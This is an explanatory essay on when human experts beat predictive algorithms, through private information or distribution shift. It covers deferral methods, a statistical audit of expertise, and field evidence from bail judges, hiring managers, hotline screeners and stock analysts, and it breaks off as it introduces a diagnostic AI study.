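# When human experts outperform algorithms because the data have changed or they know more, and how a learned system could use this

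## What can a human expert have that an algorithm lacks?

Algorithms that predict or decide from recorded data often do better than human experts on average. Experts can still beat them on particular cases, and people who want to divide work between the two need to know which cases those are. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts, from facts about a man and his habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, however good its past record, because it doesn't take broken legs into account and this one will keep the man at home.

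Most people remember Meehl's book for the opposite lesson, that formulas usually predict at least about as well as clinicians. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book's tally of 16 to 20 studies comparing the two, in which the formula did about as well or better in all but one. Pollock also quotes a later preface covering 136 studies, in which the clinician's informal judgement did better in no more than 5 percent. Broken-leg cases exist, then, but either they are rare or experts lose on other cases the accuracy they gain on these.

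The example also combines two advantages. The observer saw a fact that the formula could not use, and the man's situation had changed since the evenings that supplied the formula's data. An expert can have either advantage without the other, and the algorithm needs a different remedy for each.

### Notation

Let x be the recorded features of a case, such as a patient's age and test results, and let y be the outcome. A private feature, z, is a fact about the case that the expert can observe but the algorithm cannot. The algorithm's prediction is f(x), and the expert's is h(x,z). P is the distribution of cases the training data came from, and Q is the distribution of cases the algorithm is used on later. Any difference between P and Q is called distribution shift.

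### Private features

A private feature z helps if y still depends on z once x is known, that is, if P(y|x,z) differs from P(y|x) for some cases that occur. For example, a doctor may see that a patient is pale, but this doesn't help if x includes a blood count that already provides all the information paleness gives about the patient's risk.

Take an invented group of patients with identical records. Half of them look frail and have a 50% risk of a bad outcome; the other half have a 10% risk. The best possible f gives everyone 30%, for an average squared error of 0.21. An expert who sees the frailty and uses it perfectly gets 0.17. The gap of 0.04 is the variance of the two risks around 30%, and the same holds in general:

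E[(y − E[y|x])²] − E[(y − E[y|x,z])²] = E[Var(E[y|x,z] | x)]

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of training cases. A million more records of x would let us estimate the 30% more precisely but would leave the gap unchanged.

A more sophisticated model cannot make up for information missing from its inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, illustrate this with a risk score that emergency physicians use for bleeding in the gut. The score has nine inputs, so two patients who match on all nine get the same score. Any other function of those inputs would also fail to distinguish them. A physician who can reliably tell which of them is in danger must be using information beyond the nine inputs.

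An expert can beat an algorithm without having any information the algorithm lacks. As Alur and colleagues note, the expert may instead be applying a decision rule outside the class of models under consideration. For example, a small decision tree can lose to a doctor who has read only the same chart, and a bigger model might close that gap. An expert can also have extra information and still predict badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) constructs an expert who sees a variable hidden from the algorithm and whose predictions are poor but still carry information about that variable. Comparisons of average accuracy, such as those Meehl tallied, therefore cannot settle whether the expert has extra information.

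Which information counts as private also depends on what the record contains. Hospital algorithms typically get structured data from the patient's file, while the physician can examine the patient. If the hospital gave the model photographs and a transcript of the consultation, part of z would move into x and the physician's advantage would shrink.

### Advantages under shift

An expert has an advantage under shift if the expert's error on Q is lower than the model's, even if the model was better on P. The expert doesn't need a private feature for this, and may see exactly the same x as the model but generalize better to new conditions. Labelled data from Q, meaning new cases with known outcomes, can remove this advantage, because the model can learn the new pattern from them. But outcomes take a while to arrive, and the expert may be ahead until they do.

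Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the data changes. The joint distribution of features x and outcomes y factors as P(x)P(y|x). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the standard categories. In covariate shift, the distribution becomes Q(x)P(y|x), so the mix of cases changes but the relationship between features and outcomes does not. In concept shift, it becomes P(x)Q(y|x), so that relationship changes.

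A case from 2020 shows both. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alert and patient numbers three weeks before and three weeks after the first Covid case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

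Some of that looks like covariate shift. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a sound model should flag more of them. But there was also concept shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The chair of the committee that retired the model co-wrote the letter.

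However, nobody measured an expert's advantage in this episode. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. The nurses had complained about the volume of alerts, and people noticed that something had changed, but we cannot tell from the alert counts whether they would have identified the septic patients better than the model did.

Software can detect covariate shift without knowing any outcomes, by comparing incoming records with the training records. But a pure concept shift doesn't change how the records look, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that no method can detect it without knowing outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports the same limit for a monitor that tracks how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions.

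The distinction does not hold for out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. Comparing P(y|x) with Q(y|x) requires that x can occur under both distributions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where old and new cases do not overlap.

| | Private feature | Advantage under shift |
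|---|---|---|
| Cause | y depends on z even once x is known | Q differs from P, and the expert copes with the change better |
| Does more data help the model? | Not if it is more data on x | Yes, if it is labelled data from Q |
| Can the model notice its own failure? | No; its forecasts can be right on average and still miss what z reveals | Often for covariate shift, from x alone; for pure concept shift, only once outcomes arrive |
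| What would remove the advantage? | Recording z and training on it | Retraining on labelled data from Q |

### When a private feature reveals a shift

In practice the two advantages mix, because the thing that changed is often something nobody recorded. The algorithm's view of the world is an average over z:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x), summed over the values of z

If the way x and z together produce y stays fixed but the frequency of z changes, P(y|x) changes too. The algorithm then faces concept shift, while an expert who sees z faces only a new mix of familiar cases. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* calls relevant information missing from the features "hidden context" and attributes changes in P(y|x) to it. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also allows for hidden variables that nobody can measure directly, and *Concept Drift from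 a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift from unobserved variables separately, as "latent concept drift".

Blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, are an example. Older versions of the test came back positive almost only after a heart attack. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that newer, more sensitive versions can be positive in a variety of conditions. If the record shows only a positive result, x looks the same before and after a laboratory switches to the newer test. A clinician who knows about the switch has a private feature, z. While every hospital in the training data used the old test, z never varied and so could not improve predictions, but it became useful when the test changed.

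Removing this advantage can require both adding a column for the type of test and retraining the model. The column doesn't help until the model has seen outcomes under the new test. If some laboratories keep the old test, retraining without the column teaches the model a blend of what results mean under the two tests. Clinicians may also know that the test has changed without knowing what to conclude from its results. The same supplement cites work on the trouble doctors had in adapting to the new tests.

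Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless advise clinicians to watch for such changes by noting when a model's predictions differ from their own judgement and by asking often whether their practice has recently changed. The advice is sensible, but the letter contains no measurements of how often clinicians would catch a shift or raise a false alarm.

### Terms for sharing the work

Deferral means handing a case to a human expert instead of letting the algorithm decide. A router is the rule, usually learned, that decides which cases to defer. If r(x) = 1 sends a case to the expert and r(x) = 0 leaves it with the algorithm, the expected loss of the whole system is

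E[(1 − r(x)) · loss(f(x), y) + r(x) · loss(h(x,z), y)]

A good router has to consider how well both the model and the expert do on a case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which proposed "learning to defer", gives the example of a model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. The model should pass those cases to the doctor unless the doctor is even worse at them, in which case it should make its uncertain prediction anyway. Because the router is a function of x alone, it cannot detect the broken leg. At best, it can learn which kinds of cases tend to have one that x doesn't record.

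Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, define complementarity as a human and an algorithm together having a strictly lower expected loss than either has alone. They use invented numbers to show how the pair can fail to use a human's advantage. A doctor and an algorithm face two equally common kinds of case. On the first kind, the doctor's loss is 1 and the algorithm's is 0.35; on the second, the doctor's is 0.5 and the algorithm's is 0.65. The doctor is worse on average (0.75 against 0.5) but better on the second kind. Giving each case to whichever does better on it would achieve complementarity, with an average loss of 0.425. Instead, the doctor gives their own view 90% of the weight on the first kind and 10% on the second, and the combined loss is 0.79, worse than either alone.

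A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each case, and a collaborative policy combines a human's decisions with an algorithm's, for example by deferral. Policies are harder to learn than predictions because the data show only the outcome of the action somebody took. A lender's records, for instance, contain the profit or loss at the interest rate it offered each customer, but not what the result would have been at other rates.

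### How the advantages became assumptions

Much of the machine-learning work on deferral assumes one of these advantages without measuring it. Madras and colleagues explicitly assume a decision-maker with information the model lacks. Real decision data were hard to obtain, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second neural network and gave it an extra feature. On health insurance data, this feature was the patient's main condition, which a doctor would plausibly know. The simulated expert had an error rate of 16%, compared with the model's 21%.

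The other test used records of criminal defendants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The simulated expert's extra feature was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. For defendants who had, the expert already had the answer, which no judge could have had at the time. Its error rate of 24%, against 29% for the model, is therefore not evidence of how much judges know. The experiments can test whether a router exploits an advantage that the designers gave the simulated expert, but they cannot show that human experts have one.

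In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier and a router together. They suggest that an expert may have "side-information" that the learner lacks, for example for privacy reasons. However, their experts were synthetic or built from CIFAR10H, a set of labels people gave to the same small photographs the classifier sees. Those people may have been better at reading the pictures, but they had no private facts about them. Donahue and colleagues likewise assume that doctors learn something from talking with patients. This is hard to doubt, but it takes data to show how much of what doctors learn this way still helps predict the outcome once the chart is known.

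In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) send out-of-distribution cases to people, assuming that human reasoning often lets them adapt to new situations. As support, they cite a study in which people outperformed algorithms at pricing quotes with unique characteristics. Unusual quotes are a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliar cases, but a salesperson may also know things about the customer that are not in the database. The result would then be due as much to that extra information as to an ability to adapt. Elsewhere in the paper, Gao and colleagues write more cautiously that humans "might generalize better".

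## How can one tell whether an expert knows something the algorithm does not?

Since an expert with a poor record may still have private information, comparing average errors won't settle the question. The invented expert in *Auditing for Human Expertise* is such a case. Let the outcome be y = x + z + noise, where only the expert sees z. The algorithm predicts x, which is the best anyone can do without z. The expert looks at both features but notes only whether each is positive or negative, and makes random errors on top:

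h = sign(x) + sign(z) + noise

If x ranges evenly from −2 to 2 and z from −1 to 1, with standard normal noise, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible only reduces their error to 1.92. Yet each prediction includes sign(z), which no algorithm limited to x could supply. A second expert, who predicts sign(x) + noise, would also predict less accurately than the algorithm, but would add no information to it. The problem is to tell these two experts apart using only records of x, y and h.

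### The null hypothesis and the test

The paper's test, called ExpertTest, starts from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing to x:

H₀: y is independent of h, given x

H₀ means that, among cases with the same recorded features, knowing the expert's prediction doesn't help predict the outcome. H₀ can hold even if facts outside the record influence the expert, as long as those facts have no bearing on the outcome. The paper cites research in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. The football results aren't in any defendant's file, but a judge influenced by them only adds noise to the decision.

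The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases, starting with the two whose features are closest, then the next closest, until there are L separate pairs.
2. Compute the expert's loss on these cases, for example the share of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Then compute the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times (K times, say 1,000) and count how often the shuffled predictions have a lower loss than the real ones, breaking ties at random. That share is, to within 1/(K + 1), the p-value.

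If two cases have identical features and H₀ is true, the expert was just as likely to give the two predictions the other way round. The real data are then like one more shuffle, so their loss is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled losses. A real loss below nearly all the shuffled ones is therefore evidence against H₀. The test doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks or an algorithm for comparison, because the conclusion applies to every algorithm that sees only x.

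On simulated data from the first expert above, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test rejected H₀ in 94% of runs at the 5% threshold. When the researchers also matched cases on z, so that the expert no longer had any private information, the test rejected H₀ in 3% of runs.

### A worked example

When predictions and outcomes are both yes or no, most pairs are uninformative, because a swap changes the number of errors only if the two outcomes differ and the two predictions differ. In an informative pair, the expert got either both cases right or both wrong, and under H₀ the two are equally likely.

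Suppose a doctor has judged 200 pairs of patients with identical records. In 180 pairs the doctor made the same prediction for both patients, or both had the same outcome. In the other 20, one patient fell ill, and the doctor had predicted illness for exactly one of the two. The doctor picked the right patient 16 times. The chance of at least 16 heads in 20 coin tosses is

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

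so luck is a poor explanation. Had the doctor been right 12 times out of 20, luck alone would do as well 25% of the time.

Mistakes in the other 180 pairs don't affect the test, although they will give a doctor who predicts illness far too often a bad accuracy score. The relative seriousness of missed illnesses and false alarms doesn't affect it either, since every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds one of each or removes one of each.

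### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the gut who came to one of three hospitals in an academic health system between 2014 and 2018. For x they used the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford bleeding score described earlier. They treated the emergency physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

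The physicians did badly on accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. Admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed 27% of the adverse outcomes.

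The test nevertheless gave strong evidence that the physicians knew something beyond the nine inputs:

| Pairs (L) | Informative pairs | Of these, ordered correctly by the physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

(In the first four rows every pair was identical on x; in the last, 265 pairs were not. Breaking ties at random lowers the p-values somewhat. Five or more correct out of six has a probability of 0.109, but the test gives 0.061.)

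The result for 1,000 pairs is lopsided, but only 44 of the pairs contributed to it. The physicians sent few patients home, so few pairs contained one patient they had admitted and one they had not. The test also gives one result for all patients together, so it doesn't show which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. When Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups with identical inputs, they got 669 groups, most of them too small to show this either.

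We also don't know what information the physicians were using. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include this, and the patient's electronic record may not list it. If the record does, the hospital could give that information to a better model. Differences between hospitals may also explain the result. The researchers did not match patients on hospital, so if one hospital had sicker patients and also admitted patients more readily, pairs from different hospitals would favour the physicians even if no physician had special insight into individual patients.

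### Imperfect matches and better use of x

The study could find a thousand identical pairs because the score reduces each patient to nine coarse categories. With continuous features such as blood pressure, exact matches are rare. If two patients differ slightly, x itself may have given the expert a reason to treat them differently, and the test can mistake this for private information. At threshold α, the probability of wrongly rejecting H₀ is at most

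α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1)

Here ε is the difference between the true probability of a swap and one half in the worst-matched pair. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 adds nearly ten percentage points to this bound. In one simulation, both the outcome and the expert's prediction were the sum of three recorded features plus separate noise, so the expert had no private information. With all 500 cases forced into 250 pairs, the test wrongly rejected H₀ every time.

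More data brings matched cases closer together only slowly. The paper's upper bound on the distance between them shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n cases with d features, so halving it with nine continuous features takes 512 times as many cases. For a model that reads X-rays or clinical notes, there are almost no good matches. The researchers suggest training one model on x and another on both x and h, then comparing them on new cases. But the second model might do better just because the expert reads x better than the first model does.

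Exact matching rules this out, but in the bleeding study the patients were identical only after the score had rounded their test results. For instance, the score puts haemoglobin on a six-point scale, while the physician can read the actual number. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the raw values. No two patients were then identical, but the 1,000 closest pairs differed very little, and among them the physicians ordered 36 informative pairs correctly and 6 wrongly. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A third version matched patients only on the final score, and the physicians ordered 36 pairs correctly and 3 wrongly. That version cannot distinguish a physician with private information from one who weighs the nine inputs better than the score does.

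A high p-value is weak evidence that an expert knows nothing extra. In simulations where x did not help predict the outcome, an expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to detect their extra knowledge in 80% of runs with 200 cases. With 1,200 cases, being right about 60% of the time was enough.

### When the decision determines which outcomes exist

ExpertTest assumes that every outcome is recorded and that the expert's prediction doesn't affect it. The bleeding study only partly meets these conditions. An admitted patient could be counted as having an adverse outcome because a specialist intervened to stop the bleeding, but a discharged patient could be counted only if they died or came back. The researchers argue that this matters much less than it might, because different doctors decide on admission and intervention, and because the hospitals can see who returns. But the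 researchers could see returns only within the same hospital system, and they counted only returns for bleeding. If a patient would have needed an intervention had they been admitted, but recovered at home or went to another hospital, the decision to discharge them looks correct. Some of the 42 correctly ordered pairs may include such patients.

In many other settings, the outcome is missing for one of the decisions. This is called the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it at a microlending company that had repayment data only for the loans its officers approved.

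Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. An officer approves 60, of whom 6 default, and refuses 40. If the officer was guessing, about 10% of the 40 would have defaulted, but the share might have been far higher if the officer spotted something worrying about them. The data are the same in both cases because refused applicants have no outcomes. ExpertTest cannot distinguish the cases, since an informative pair needs one approved and one refused applicant, with outcomes for both.

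An algorithm trained on these records has the same difficulty. It learns the default rate among approved applicants, P(y | x, approved), which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes from the rate among all applicants, P(y | x). The two are equal if, given x, approval is unrelated to whether the applicant would repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses an assumption of this kind to get exact estimates, and gives only partial estimates when decision-makers see more than the record. Anyone auditing the loan officers cannot make that assumption, because it amounts to H₀.

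Without it, one can still work out a range. If an algorithm would approve all 100 applicants, between 6 and 46 of them would default. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty in comparing an algorithm with a human generally grows with the share of cases that the human refuses and the algorithm would accept. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. The algorithm starts with the applicants a lenient officer approved and refuses the riskiest until its approval rate matches a stricter officer's. Comparing its default rate with the stricter officer's can show which of the two decides better, but it doesn't isolate what the officer privately knows.

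### Information that changes no decision

If an expert passes the audit, a hospital considering paying for their opinion also needs to know whether that opinion would change what the hospital does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that audits of extra predictive information measure the wrong thing for this purpose.

In the invented example from earlier, the algorithm estimates a 30% risk for every patient because their records are identical, but the risk is 50% for the frail half and 10% for the rest. Suppose correctly admitting a patient earns 5 points, correctly sending one home earns 1, and mistakes earn nothing. Admission is then the better choice whenever the risk exceeds 1/6, so the algorithm admits them all. An expert who can see frailty would send the 10% group home, which earns an average of 0.9 points per patient in that group instead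 of 0.5. Consulting the expert therefore adds an average of 0.2 points per patient across both groups. If the rewards are reversed, so that correct discharges earn 5 points and correct admissions earn 1, the threshold rises to 5/6. Everyone then goes home with or without the expert, so consulting the expert adds nothing, even though the expert knows as much as before.

Shah and colleagues call the missing quantity boundary regret. It is what one loses by sticking with the algorithm's choice after hearing the expert:

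BR(x,h) = (best expected reward given x and h) − (expected reward of the algorithm's choice given x and h)

Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting the expert on a case equals the expected boundary regret. The possible updated risks average out to the original risk (for example, equally likely updates to 50% and 10% average 30%), so the algorithm's choice earns the same on average with or without a consultation. Any gain must come from reports that make another action better. If no report could change the best action, the consultation has no decision value, however much it improves the forecast. The result is a form of a classical identity about the value of information, and they also checked it in the proof language Lean. It assumes a fixed set of actions, fixed rewards and correctly updated beliefs.

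They then measured the gap on chest X-rays, using a pretrained image classifier and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions in 500 images, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. Across all 25, adding the radiologist's reading improved the forecasts substantially. When the two kinds of correct decision were rewarded equally, cases where the reading improved the forecast more tended to have higher boundary regret (an average rank correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm was penalized five times as heavily as a missed disease, 18 of the 25 combinations had no boundary regret. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97% had none.

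This matters if a hospital can afford only a few human readings. The table shows the average gain in reward per case when radiologists review 10% of cases, chosen in four different ways:

| Costs | Highest expected boundary regret | Closest to the decision threshold | Most expected improvement in the forecast | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Missed disease costs 5 times as much | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
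| False alarm costs 5 times as much | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Choosing cases by how much the radiologist would improve the forecast did little better than choosing at random. Picking the cases closest to the threshold achieved most of the available gain and required no estimate of what the radiologist would say.

Because the radiologists and the classifier looked at the same X-rays, the experiment doesn't show that the radiologists had a private feature. What they added to this one model's score may have come from reading the images better. The correct answer for each image was the majority vote of the other four radiologists, which may overstate the accuracy of a radiologist who shares their habits. Boundary regret is also sensitive to errors in the estimated risks. In a simulated stress test, multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.7 produced false positive rates from 0% to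 51% among cases whose true boundary regret was zero.

The new paper disagrees with the earlier audit less than its title suggests, because *Auditing for Human Expertise* presents its test as a check on a necessary condition for complementarity and leaves open whether anyone can use the information. To measure how much the physicians' knowledge in the bleeding study could improve decisions, the hospital would first have to decide how many needless admissions it would accept to avoid sending home one patient who needed care.

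## Where has extra information let experts beat algorithms, and where has it not?

Courts, employers and public agencies often show their staff an algorithm's recommendation and let them overrule it. If the staff have useful information the algorithm lacks, their overrides should produce better results than the algorithm alone. In field studies across several professions, most of the experts did worse by overruling the algorithm, though some did better.

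### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether a defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. The law lets the judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or a new arrest. A scoring system that adds up points for facts such as age and previous arrests recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it would have released and releasing 54% of the people it would have detained.

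A judge might overrule the system just because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers, so the study compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the algorithm also gets to release 85%, starting with the lowest scores. The judge's effect is then

ΔM = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate among the same share of defendants, chosen by lowest score)

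The second rate is subject to the selective labels problem, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are missing. If we fill in those outcomes with the best and worst cases, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful.

Angelova and colleagues got a much narrower estimate because the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants that judge released, using all defendants below a given risk score. They fitted a line through the 62 points and used its value at 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. Repeating this for different scores gave an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct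 rate at each release rate. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

At the same release rate, the misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher among the people the judges released than among those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. Random choice would give a misconduct rate of about 14.7% regardless of how many people were released, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges released.

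The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent offences and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They ran these checks because the judges might have been trying to prevent only the more serious kinds of misconduct.

It is less certain that a minority of judges beat the algorithm than that most did worse. The 10% estimate has a standard error of six percentage points. When the researchers replaced the points system with a more sophisticated model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who beat it fell to 5%, which is within one standard error of zero. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for noise, which luck alone wouldn't produce. Angelova and colleagues published the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025,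 with the same result of 90% and 10%.

### Do the better judges know more?

The researchers then classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% chance of doing worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise, so even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would count as high-skill. The high-skill group still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm on average, while the low-skill group had 3.5 points more.

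Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to private information, mainly by ruling out differences in how the judges used the information available to the algorithm. High-skill and low-skill judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The researchers also trained models to predict each group's decisions from x, the facts the algorithm used. When they used these models to choose whom to release, the misconduct rate was nearly the same for both. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. So the groups differ in the part of their decisions that x does not predict.

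In this court, most of the information that judges had and the algorithm lacked was already written down. Judges read a report that includes a description of the charges, the defendant's address, and any warnings from a pretrial officer, for example that the defendant threatens a victim, none of which the algorithm uses. Judges generally decide from the report before the hearing, which is held by video, lasts less than five minutes and rarely includes a question from the judge. A better algorithm could therefore use much of what the judges knew.

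The groups used this information differently. Low-skill judges were more likely than high-skill judges to detain people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people the pretrial officer had warned about, even though those warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey about how they set money bail, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

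However, these facts explain little of the high-skill judges' success. When the researchers added the coded information from the reports to their model of those judges' decisions, it accounted for 0.1 points of the 1.5-point advantage, with a standard error of 0.6. The judges may have used details that the researchers did not code, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The researchers sorted judges by their results, so some of the high-skill group were probably lucky. The high-skill judges were also 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions on release and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions prevent misconduct, the judges reduced it by choosing better actions, and may have been no better at predicting who was dangerous. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the causes suggestive, which seems right to me.

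Some extra information made decisions worse. The researchers found that after judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. The low-skill judges accounted for the drop, and the high-skill judges showed no detectable change.

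Judges may also follow or overrule a recommendation for reasons unrelated to what they know. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

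### Hiring managers

Hiring managers seem well placed to use information that a job test misses, because they can meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to an early version of the paper, 131 locations adopted the test at different times. Managers were told whether each applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom group. The firms encouraged them to use the result but let them decide whom to hire.

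*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that testing applicants increased the average tenure of hires by about 15%. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average, judged mainly by how long the hires stayed.

This is a comparison of managers, so some individual exceptions may still have been right. A manager may have spotted an excellent applicant with a poor score but lost more on other exceptions. The managers may also have been good at predicting who would stay. Their main duty was to fill vacancies, and a manager in a hurry might knowingly hire someone likely to leave. In either case, the firm did not benefit from whatever the managers learned about applicants.

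Research on doctors is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

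### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

Experts sometimes have correct information where the algorithm's is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. Because of a fault, the system miscalculated some inputs and showed staff some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

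The staff's decisions changed when the agency introduced the tool, so they had not been ignoring it altogether. They seem to have had some ability to tell good scores from bad ones. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives a likely reason: the miscalculated inputs concerned families' earlier contact with child-welfare services, and the staff could look up the correct history themselves.

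The algorithm received a corrupted copy of x, while the staff could see the real one. The correct history was a private feature only until somebody repaired the fault. If the training data had been correct, the fault was also a distribution shift, because the model was now getting inputs calculated differently. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they know things a working algorithm does not. The staff also only partly resisted the errors. Following wrong scores less often is a sign of better judgement, but it does not measure what happened to the children.

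### Stock analysts

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that uses company disclosures, industry trends and macroeconomic indicators. It predicted stock returns better than most human analysts, and had the advantage when information was transparent but there was a lot of it. Human analysts did better when knowledge of the institution mattered most, such as for firms that had many intangible assets or were in financial distress.

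Intangible assets, such as research or a brand, are hard to value from a company's accounts, so an analyst who knows the managers and the industry may well have useful information that the AI lacks. The analysts' advantage with financially distressed firms is harder to explain. Analysts may hear things about a struggling firm that its disclosures leave out, but such firms are also unusual, and the AI may have had too few examples to learn from. In that case, the advantage would come from handling unfamiliar cases better.

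Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's significantly improved on the AI alone and substantially reduced extreme errors. So the analysts' forecasts, like the emergency physicians' decisions, were useful despite being less accurate on average. They contained information that this AI had not extracted from its data, though a stronger model might have found some of it in the disclosures.

Analysts whose employers had built up AI capabilities caught up with the AI after "alternative data" became available. This is data from outside the usual company reports, such as satellite images or card payments. New data can therefore help experts as well as algorithms, provided the experts have the tools to use it.

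### When the AI can ask for information

The bail algorithm and the job test had fixed inputs. Newer AI systems can ask questions and order tests, so they can get facts that only the expert would otherwise have. Microsoft researchers tested one such system, MAI-DxO, against physicians in a study that *Science* published in October 2026.

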